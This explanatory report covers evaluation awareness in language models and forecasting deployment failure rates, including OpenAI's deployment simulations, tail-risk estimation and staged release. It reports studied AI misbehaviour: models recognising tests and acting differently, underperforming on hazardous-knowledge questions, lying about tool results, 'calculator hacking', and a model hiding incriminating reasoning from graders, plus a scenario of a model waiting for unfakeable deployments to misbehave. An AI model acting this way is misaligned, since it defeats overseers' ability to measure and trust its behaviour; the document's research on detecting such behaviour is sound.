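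Part of that distance comes from differences other than testing. The evaluation transcripts were mostly short questions, while the deployment transcripts included many coding sessions, so the judge models could use the task to tell them apart. Which model wrote a deployment transcript also explained 11% of the variation in scores. Every judge model in Li and colleagues' comparison rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

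Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined separately whether a task and its surroundings make a test recognisable. They took coding tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran them again in a simulation, where a second model played the user and wrote the tools' responses. They then showed several Claude models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But realistic surroundings were not enough to disguise an unusual task. When the simulated task was safety research that the model had an opportunity to sabotage, every model judged it more test-like than real use.

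Training can also make a model more aware that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. Filtering the training data may not prevent this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which such remarks became more frequent even though the researchers had removed from the data every example that mentioned an evaluation.

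### Recognition that the model does not mention

Developers usually measure awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. When these become rarer, the model may have stopped recognising tests or just stopped mentioning them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of tests mentioned unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. One developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of such remarks in safety tests with the rate in live traffic, but warns that a lack of remarks is not evidence of a lack of awareness.

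In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) applied a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the internal activity of six open-weight models. The probe distinguished evaluation prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's scores barely predicted which prompts would produce such a sign.

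Srivastava proposes using probes to get around the lower bound, but the developer must know how accurate the probe is, and measuring that requires examples in which someone knows whether the model recognised the test. Donnelly and colleagues created such examples by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign "§" to its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In one setup, the model added the sign to 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but to only 5% of the harmful requests in the safety benchmark HarmBench, compared with about 15% of real conversations. They then tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of method on the model's internal activity before the sign appeared. None could reliably predict the sign, although the model relied on conspicuous cues that should have made the task easy.

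Anthropic has had some success with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, summarises an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used it. The measured rate of test awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. The rate was also 4% on ordinary deployment conversations, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of test awareness.

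### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. Qi, Zhang and colleagues did this with seven open-weight models in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026). In one task, the models filled in records, such as tax reports, from a given set of facts. Telling the models about the test reduced the average share of distorted records from 32.4% to 25.4%. But distortion fell in only about a third of the 35 combinations of model and scenario, and nearly all of those decreases varied between repeated runs.

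Qi and colleagues also asked the models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In six of the seven models, disclosure lowered accuracy on these questions slightly more than on harmless ones, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. This looks like caution, but a developer testing for dangerous knowledge would underestimate how much the model has.

Models may react differently when they notice on their own that they are being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, the models' reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of hazardous episodes that called for a single response and in 6% of those with step-by-step control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it was suspicious and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard could both suggest a test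 and make the safe choice easier. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, the model went ahead with a pour after reasoning that the right answer might be to refuse but that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

Editing a model's reasoning gives better evidence about cause. Donnelly and colleagues report that when Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed reasoning about tests, the rate of covert actions changed. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, describes similar edits to the reasoning of eight open-weight models, which then continued from the edited text. The distribution of their answers shifted only slightly across the benchmarks. These results do not directly conflict, because one concerns covert actions and the other concerns benchmark answers. The second study also covers only awareness that models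 state, so unstated awareness could have a larger effect.

Some models behave worse when they recognise a test. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request that seems to have no real consequences. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that when 371 role-playing prompts were rewritten to look more like real use, deception fell by about 25% and honesty rose by about 13%. However, rewriting a prompt can change more than how much it resembles a test.

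The direction of the effect may depend on what the model treats as the purpose of the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. Developers therefore can't assume that awareness always makes tests overstate the risk in real use, or always makes them understate it.

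For common failures, the distortion may be moderate. Suppose a model has the failure rates of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and suspects it is being tested in half of all test episodes but never in deployment. The test would show a failure rate of 31.5%, compared with 39% in deployment. Applying the same ratio to rare failures would be risky, because the rates in these two experiments were about a quarter or higher. They can't show whether a failure that occurs once in a thousand real conversations disappears completely in tests.

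### Tests have to be safe

A developer can't let an untrusted model do serious damage to find out whether it would. A test therefore has to limit what the model can do, while a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world. *Bounding eval awareness of human level AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. A model that could tell whether its actions had real consequences could behave well in every test and badly in some deployments. It would need to notice only a few good opportunities to do harm, even if it couldn't recognise deployment reliably. Developers can't measure this ability directly before release, because a pretend deployment also has to be safe.

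Souly and colleagues partly answer this question by arguing that if the test and deployment use the same tasks, those tasks will make the model suspect a test equally often in both, so the test still represents deployment. The density-ratio bound allows for some difference between test and deployment inputs. It holds however good the model is at spotting tests, provided that the cap on the ratio applies to complete inputs, including every cue that could reveal a test. But the ratio is infinite if deployment gives the model powers that no test can imitate.

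Developers can also make tests more realistic. Anthropic rebuilt implausible scenarios in Petri, its automated testing tool, and added a classifier that checks for realism. Both changes lowered the measured rate of test awareness in a trial with 10 models. Simulated deployments by Williams and colleagues also produced awareness rates much closer to those in real use than traditional tests did. These results come from current models, and later ones might detect differences between tests and real use that current models miss.

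*Bounding eval awareness of human level AI* proposes using people to set an upper limit on how well a model could recognize that it is being tested. A trusted team would explore test environments and genuinely dangerous ones, with real access to the internet and computing clusters, and try to tell them apart. The team could also train a classifier on transcripts of its attempts, in case a model can pick up patterns in text that people miss. If neither the team nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, a model with roughly the abilities of a human expert probably could not either.

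According to the essay, this would be expensive and would not work for models far beyond human ability. A model might also decide where to look next using patterns that people can't see, and the classifier would miss this because it only analyses what the team has already explored. Even a successful result would rule out only one way for a model to hide bad behaviour.

A reader of the essay also objected that a model could wait to misbehave until it meets the one deployment in a billion that is too complex for anybody to have faked. A much smaller number of test environments can't show that no such deployment exists. One extra failure in a billion outputs adds only 0.0000001 percentage points to the failure rate, so this hardly matters for a certificate on that rate. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, a low failure rate is little reassurance.

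## How well do forecasts made before release match behaviour after it?

OpenAI forecast failure rates before three releases in its GPT-5 series and measured the real rates afterwards. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rates, but one was too low by a factor of 21.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They sample recent ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A language-model grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned and claiming that unfinished work is done. The forecast is the share of replies the grader flags. After the release, the team runs the same grader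 on real conversations with the new model.

This method takes test inputs from real use, at their natural frequencies, to try to make the distance between P and Q small, but it doesn't measure that distance. The inputs still come from conversations with an older model, and users may ask a new model for different things.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The team made forecasts for the last three models, in retrospect for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts about six weeks later, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. All of the conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The data exclude enterprise customers, outside software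 that calls the models directly, and conversations with file attachments, so the results may not hold for that traffic.

### Predicting which failures become more common

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test for this, a set of "challenging prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Nine kinds of harmful content over three releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). The gap was smaller over all 27 changes, where the simulation was right on 20 and the challenging prompts on 16.

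Three of the six wrong forecasts from the challenging prompts concern extremism. None of the four models failed on any extremism prompt, so the forecast was no change from one release to the next. In real use, the failure rate per 100,000 replies rose from 0.1 for GPT-5 to 2.0 for GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 for GPT-5.2, and rose to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across the 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

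A high correlation between forecast and observed rates is easier to achieve than it sounds, because GPT-5.4's rates range from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 and failures that were common in one release tend to be common in the next. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level.

### Copying the last release's rates

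The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption of no change, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The table shows six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
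|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The score measures how improbable the real number of failures would be if the forecast were right, so errors on common failures usually worsen it the most. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

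The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need accurate forecasts for categories with changes this large, but they don't know before release which ones those will be. The comparison also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11.

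Williams and colleagues converted the results from the challenging prompts into forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates and compared these with the simulation. The simulation scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before the release, did not significantly beat either the challenging prompts (p = 0.13) or the assumption of no change (p = 0.64).

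A forecast that assumes no change from the previous model cannot predict the rate of a new behaviour, a weakness that did not show up with GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a developer forecasting that release had no earlier rate to use. An automated audit of the simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found the behaviour before release.

For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. It concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting any behaviour that appears ten times. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it can find calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

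### Where the errors came from

The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by only about a factor of three.

Once real GPT-5.4 conversations existed, Williams and colleagues could find out why the forecasts had missed. They ran the simulation again, with GPT-5.4 replying to messages from its own users instead of GPT-5.2's users. Any difference between this new simulation and reality can't come from the messages. It must come from the simulated environment, meaning the tools and the software that runs the model. The difference between the two simulations, on the other hand, shows the effect of changes in what users wrote. The two effects multiply:

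forecast / real rate = (rate on old messages / rate on new messages) × (rate on new messages / real rate)

Apart from the real rate, both rates on the right-hand side are simulated. With a perfect environment, the error in any category would have been at most a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error.

The change in users' messages is a covariate shift, but the largest errors came from the mismatch in the environment. That mismatch is a conditional shift, so comparing old and new messages could not have revealed it.

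A developer can look for errors in its simulation before a release by simulating the previous model on that model's own conversations and comparing the result with its real behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour, and several of the errors for other misbehaviour were too large to be noise. Williams and colleagues suspect that the errors for GPT-5.4 arose mainly because the simulation ran the model on different software from the real service, a difference they have since fixed. The check might still miss a problem that affects only the new model, for example if that model uses a tool its predecessor rarely used.

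Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations for forecasts. Their own comparison covers only the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, so the drift also limits what can be concluded from it.

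### Whether the model can recognise the simulation

Messages from real users give a model few clues that it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests the figure was at least 98.9%, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The team also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

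Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and change things outside the conversation. Since an unreleased model can't safely do this on live systems, Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tested the simulation's realism by showing a judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. At first the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the tool simulator was given the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

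Simulated sessions with later models have been less convincing in this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, in which the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. Its 57.4% accuracy implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.08 between real and simulated sessions. Some of that distance may come from differences between models, since the real sessions came from several older ones. But a certificate that added this distance to the failure rate would give a bound above 8%, while severe misbehaviour occurred in only 0.063% of simulated tasks.

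Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Part of the difference may come from the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, showed awareness in 2.8% of the same simulated tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%. This is some evidence that awareness did not produce the improvement, but OpenAI could not exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so in its written reasoning.

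Forecasts for coding agents have had one partial check. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real use by its staff, it found an increase similar in size to the predicted one.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors have no access to recent ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, significantly more often than chance.

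Forecasts from older conversations work as well as they do because many failures depend more on the model than on the details of the request. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with two more models, found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat messages as in real use, although the messages were more than a year older than the model. But the correlation between forecast and real rates was only 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations and contains little agentic work.

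Auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average WildChat error from 2.5 to 3.1 for the categories that depend on reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled, however, for one category, in which the model presents uncertain information as certain.

### Failures too rare to simulate

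OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Researchers have to forecast such failures from tests in which nothing went wrong.

A model may refuse a request a thousand times in a row and still have a small probability of giving a harmful response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for each prompt in a small test and then predict the highest probability for any prompt in a much larger deployment.

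Jones and colleagues' method relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ probability of eliciting the behaviour being tested, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of 10^(−4.5), and the worst of 100,000 about 10^(−3.4), or 0.04%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

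One test used requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with several versions of Anthropic's Claude models. When forecasts extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts for the worst single prompt, across all the test and deployment sizes, were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off.

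Measuring these small probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive, and Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer as a substitute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, sample k responses from it, and weight each one:

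estimated probability = (1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · hᵢ

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of response xᵢ under the original model, q(xᵢ) is its probability under the unsafe version, and hᵢ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. This is importance weighting applied to outputs instead of inputs, and the weights are exact because the evaluator can compute both probabilities. The method requires access to the model's parameters, but it can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers.

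Small probabilities of a harmful answer were common. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each question, they found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the questions.

The probabilities were also extremely sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite each question in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewrite. If users chose each of the 26 wordings equally often, the average probability would be at least 0.7%, thousands of times the original figure. Such jumps are direct evidence against the smoothness that a bound based on transport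 distance needs.

Testing many wordings can deal with this problem if deployment uses the same mix of wordings. Angell and colleagues randomly divided 7,725 rewritten questions into a test set with 30% of them and a simulated deployment with the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test questions whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that the worst of n deployment questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

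This formula predicted the worst cases in the simulated deployment well. But the split was random, so rewrites of nearly every question must have ended up in both sets, and the two distributions were the same by design. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment prompts come from one distribution. Both methods help with failures too rare for an ordinary test, but a shift can still make their forecasts wrong, as it did in Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment.

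### What three past releases guarantee

A developer could use its track record of forecasts to produce a certificate. It would find the largest factor by which any real rate exceeded its forecast across all past releases, multiply the forecasts for the next release by that factor, and publish the results as upper bounds.

The probability that these bounds hold is easy to calculate if releases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their errors is equally likely. With k past releases and one new one, each of the k + 1 is equally likely to have the largest error. The new release therefore has a larger error than all the others with probability 1/(k + 1), and the bounds hold with probability

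k/(k + 1)

This method is conformal prediction with each release treated as one data point. Three releases give 75% confidence, nine give 90%, and a developer needs nineteen to reach 95%. If the largest error among the three GPT-5 forecasts was a factor of 21, a forecast of 2 failures per 100,000 becomes a bound of 42 per 100,000 at 75% confidence. OpenAI's main releases came about two months apart from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At that pace, checking nineteen releases would take more than three years.

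Like other conformal guarantees, the 75% holds only on average over the track records a developer might have had. If releases are independent and a share c of future releases will have errors within some range, the probability that k releases all have errors within that range is c^k. Setting this to 5%, as in the zero-failure bound, gives c = 37% for three releases, so the developer can be 95% confident only that at least 37% of future releases will have errors no larger than the largest past one. Raising that share to 95% takes 59 releases.

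### Why 60 forecasts do not count as 60 cases

With 20 categories in each of three releases, the developer has 60 past errors. Putting k = 60 into the formula gives a 98% probability that a single category in the next release stays within its bound, but the next release has 20 categories. Even if all 80 errors were exchangeable, the largest would be among the 20 new ones with probability 20/80. The probability that all the new rates stay within their bounds would therefore be 75%, the same as before.

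The 98% is doubtful even for one category, because errors in the same release share causes. All 20 forecasts use the same simulation software, grader and sample of users. A badly simulated browser can distort the forecast rates of calculator hacking, lying about tools and fabricated facts all at once. The design effect for families of similar prompts gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost. If errors within a release have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the 60 errors are equivalent to about six independent ones.

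### Why the next release may not resemble the last three

Exchangeability requires that the newest release be no more likely than any other to have the largest error. If forecasts get slightly worse with each release, the newest always has the largest error, and the bounds fail every time, no matter how long the track record is.

New capabilities could make forecasts less reliable. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyberattacks, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Conversations with weaker models may contain few requests that would reveal how Astra uses this ability. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that forecasts will stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

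Improving the simulation can also prevent earlier forecasts from being checked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives new forecasts but describes the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates. The changes probably made later forecasts more accurate, but they left the number of checked releases at three. They also made the errors from those releases less relevant, because the software that caused the largest errors is no longer in use.

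Comparing forecasts with the rates measured after release can't reveal failures that the grader misses. Both figures come from the same grader, so these failures are missing from both, and the forecast looks accurate. For several kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to establish intent. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If later models continue this trend, forecasts could match the measured rates more and more closely while the true rate of deception rises.

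## What can a developer guarantee without a figure for the shift?

Before a release, most developers have clean test results, no upper bound on the shift, and too few past releases for a track record to guarantee much. They can still make an honest statement about deployment by publishing the size of shift at which their claim could fail, restricting the deployment to keep the shift small, labeling a random sample of real outputs, or giving a forecast without a guarantee.

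### Reporting the failure point

Suppose a model has no failures in a test on 3,000 prompts, which certifies an evaluation risk of at most 0.1%, and customers can tolerate a failure rate of 1% in use. The developer can solve the bounds for known shifts to find the smallest shift that could break the 1% limit, which is a total variation distance of 0.009 or a density ratio of 10. This failure point depends only on the evaluation distribution, so the developer can certify it from evaluation data alone. With 95% confidence, no smaller shift takes the failure rate above 1%.

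| Tolerated failure rate | Total variation | Largest density ratio | Chi-square | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.001 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 10 | 0.081 | 0.986 |
| 5% | 0.049 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.86 |

The limit holds if the real shift is within any one of the figures in its row, so a developer should publish figures for several measures of shift. The medical chatbot's shift had a total variation distance of 0.18, which is 20 times the figure for a 1% limit. But its largest density ratio was 10, which is just within the figure for that measure, so the 1% limit still holds.

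The last column comes from Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*. They take a quantity whose sign matters, such as the tolerated failure rate minus the actual one, and find the closest distribution under which it falls to zero. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from the original, the s-value is e^(−D). A value near 1 means that a tiny shift could overturn the finding. The search over all distributions reduces to a search over one number, λ:

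s = minimum over λ of the average under P of e^(λZ)

For a 1% limit, Z is 0.01 for an acceptable output and −0.99 for a failure. At an evaluation risk of 0.1%, the minimum is 0.986.

The s-value measures something that ordinary significance tests do not. Gupta and Rothenhäusler computed it for Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets built to give nearly the same regression line. The slope has a p-value of 0.002 in all four, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The s-values of 0 mean that no reweighting of the data in the last two sets can make the slope zero.

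One proposed rule is to treat any s-value above 0.6 as a warning, though its proposers add that the threshold should depend on the shift one expects. The rule doesn't suit rare failures, because with a 1% limit on deployment risk, the evaluation risk would have to be below one in a trillion trillion to bring the s-value under 0.6.

The estimate of s is more seriously misleading when the evaluation finds no failures. Gupta and Rothenhäusler estimate s by averaging over the observed data, and no reweighting of 3,000 clean results produces a failure, so the estimate is 0, the most stable value possible. To avoid this, the developer has to use the certified 0.1% in the formula instead of the observed zero.

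Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a closely related measure, the smallest shift that raises a system's average loss to a chosen limit. For failures, it equals D, about 0.014 in the example. They argue that people find it easier to say how much deterioration they would accept than how large a shift they expect. They prove that the measure becomes harder to estimate as the accepted deterioration grows.

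Few customers could say whether 0.014 is large. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's directional s-values are easier to interpret because they let only one variable's distribution change. Suppose the medical chatbot's failure rates are known to be 0.5% on medical questions and 0.05% on others, and the limit is 0.3%. The s-value is 0.998 if any shift is possible and 0.22 if only the mix of topics can change. In the second case, the failure rate exceeds the limit when medical questions make up more than 56% of use. The developer can publish that threshold and monitor the share of medical questions without labelling any outputs. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend collecting new data on the variables that a finding is sensitive to.

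The 56% figure still assumes that failure rates within each topic stay the same. More generally, a failure point shows customers what they would have to believe about the shift, but it isn't evidence for that belief. Neither a published s-value nor the chi-square bound provides any information about requests in Welsh.

### Capping the shift by design

A developer who controls the deployment can make some shifts impossible. The simplest way is to turn away some of the requests that are much more common in use than in the test. The developer chooses a cap B, and the system answers every request whose density ratio w is at most B, and the others with probability B/w. No kind of request then reaches the model more than B times as often as in the test. Under covariate shift, failures per incoming request are therefore at most B times the evaluation risk.

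With B = 2, the medical chatbot would answer one medical question in five and send the rest, 16% of all traffic, to a person or an older model. The new model's failures fall from 0.14% of requests to 0.06%, within the guaranteed 0.12%, but there will also be mistakes in the answers to the diverted questions. The system never answers requests that could not have occurred in the test.

This guarantee requires the density ratio of every request, but developers can usually estimate ratios only for broad groups of requests. A cap on the ratio for medical questions as a group doesn't support the guarantee if those questions shift from doses for adults to doses for toddlers.

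Many systems use a cruder filter that diverts anything unfamiliar. If 1% of requests are of a new kind and the filter catches 90% of them, the rest still get through and make up 0.1% of all requests. The model might fail on all of those, which would raise a certified failure rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. The developer also has to know that the filter catches 90%, and can measure this only on new kinds of request that somebody has already thought of. The coding agent behaved well with 20-row databases, but such a filter would let through requests about real databases because they look familiar.

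None of these filters limits a conditional shift. The developer can avoid causing such a shift itself by keeping the model, its standing instructions, its temperature and its tools exactly as they were in the test. This is worth doing because a mismatch in the simulated environment caused OpenAI's largest forecasting errors. But the developer can't stop the correct answer to a question from changing, as it did when Messi changed clubs.

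Releasing in stages does cover conditional shifts. Suppose the developer sends a random 1% of requests to the new model and the rest to the old one. Then

overall failure rate ≤ 0.99 × (old model's failure rate) + 0.01

This bound holds even if the new model fails on every request, and it requires no assumption about tests or test awareness. If the old model fails 0.1% of the time, the overall failure rate is at most about 1.1%.

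The bound limits only the failure rate, so the number of failures can still be large. A service with ten million requests a day could produce 100,000 failures a day from the new model alone. The formula also counts each request separately, so it leaves out harm to people who never sent a request, such as when an agent deletes a shared database. The bound loosens as the release grows, to 10 percentage points at a tenth of traffic and 50 at half.

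To expand safely, the developer needs evidence from the earlier stage. That evidence carries over only if the next group of users resembles the first, so it is better to choose the first users at random than to run a trial with staff or volunteers. Even random selection can't protect against changes from one month to the next.

### Buying deployment labels

A developer can bound deployment risk without assuming any limit on the distribution shift by labeling a random sample of real deployment outputs. If a sample of 2,995 outputs contains no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. To show a rate of at most one in a million with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3 million outputs with no failures. If a judge needs a minute for each output, the smaller sample takes about 50 hours and the larger one about 25 working years.

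Those figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs, it will raise about 15 false alarms in the smaller sample, which a second reviewer can check in an afternoon. Missed failures are harder to correct, because nobody looks at the outputs that the judge passes.

If the judge catches all ten of ten known failures, the developer can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it catches at least 69% of failures. The clean labels show, also at 97.5% confidence, that the rate of failures the judge would flag is at most 0.123%. Dividing by 0.69 gives a certificate of 0.18%, and the two chances of error add up to the usual 5%. This works only if the ten known failures are typical of failures in use, and a developer with a random sample of those would already know a good deal about deployment.

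People use the model while the developer collects labels. If the developer labels 1% of outputs, collecting 2,995 labels takes about 300,000 outputs. Even if none of the labeled outputs is a failure, about 300 failures could already have reached users.

If the model is worse than that, labelling will reveal it sooner, but only after some harm. Each failure has a 1% chance of being in the labelled sample, so on average about 100 failures occur by the time a judge sees one. That average is the same whether the model fails on one output in ten or one in a million. Only labelling a larger share of outputs reduces it, for example to 20 if 5% are labelled. Labelling is therefore the wrong safeguard against failures that could kill someone, because even one is too many.

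A developer can avoid the harm by running the new model on live requests without showing anyone its replies. The labels are then accurate for first replies, but users are still responding to the old model, so the rest of each conversation may differ from what it would be with the new one. As with simulation, an agent's actions are hard to test this way.

### Checking the labels as they arrive

Developers tend to look at labels before the full sample is ready and publish when the results look good, which can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the true failure rate is just above 0.1%, and the developer publishes as soon as the ordinary bound falls to 0.1%. That happens after 2,995 labels with no failures, about 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two or 7,750 with three. Each of these results has a probability of 5%, but the chance of reaching at least one of them is about 11%. A developer who keeps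 labelling until the bound falls to 0.1% will almost certainly publish a false certificate eventually.

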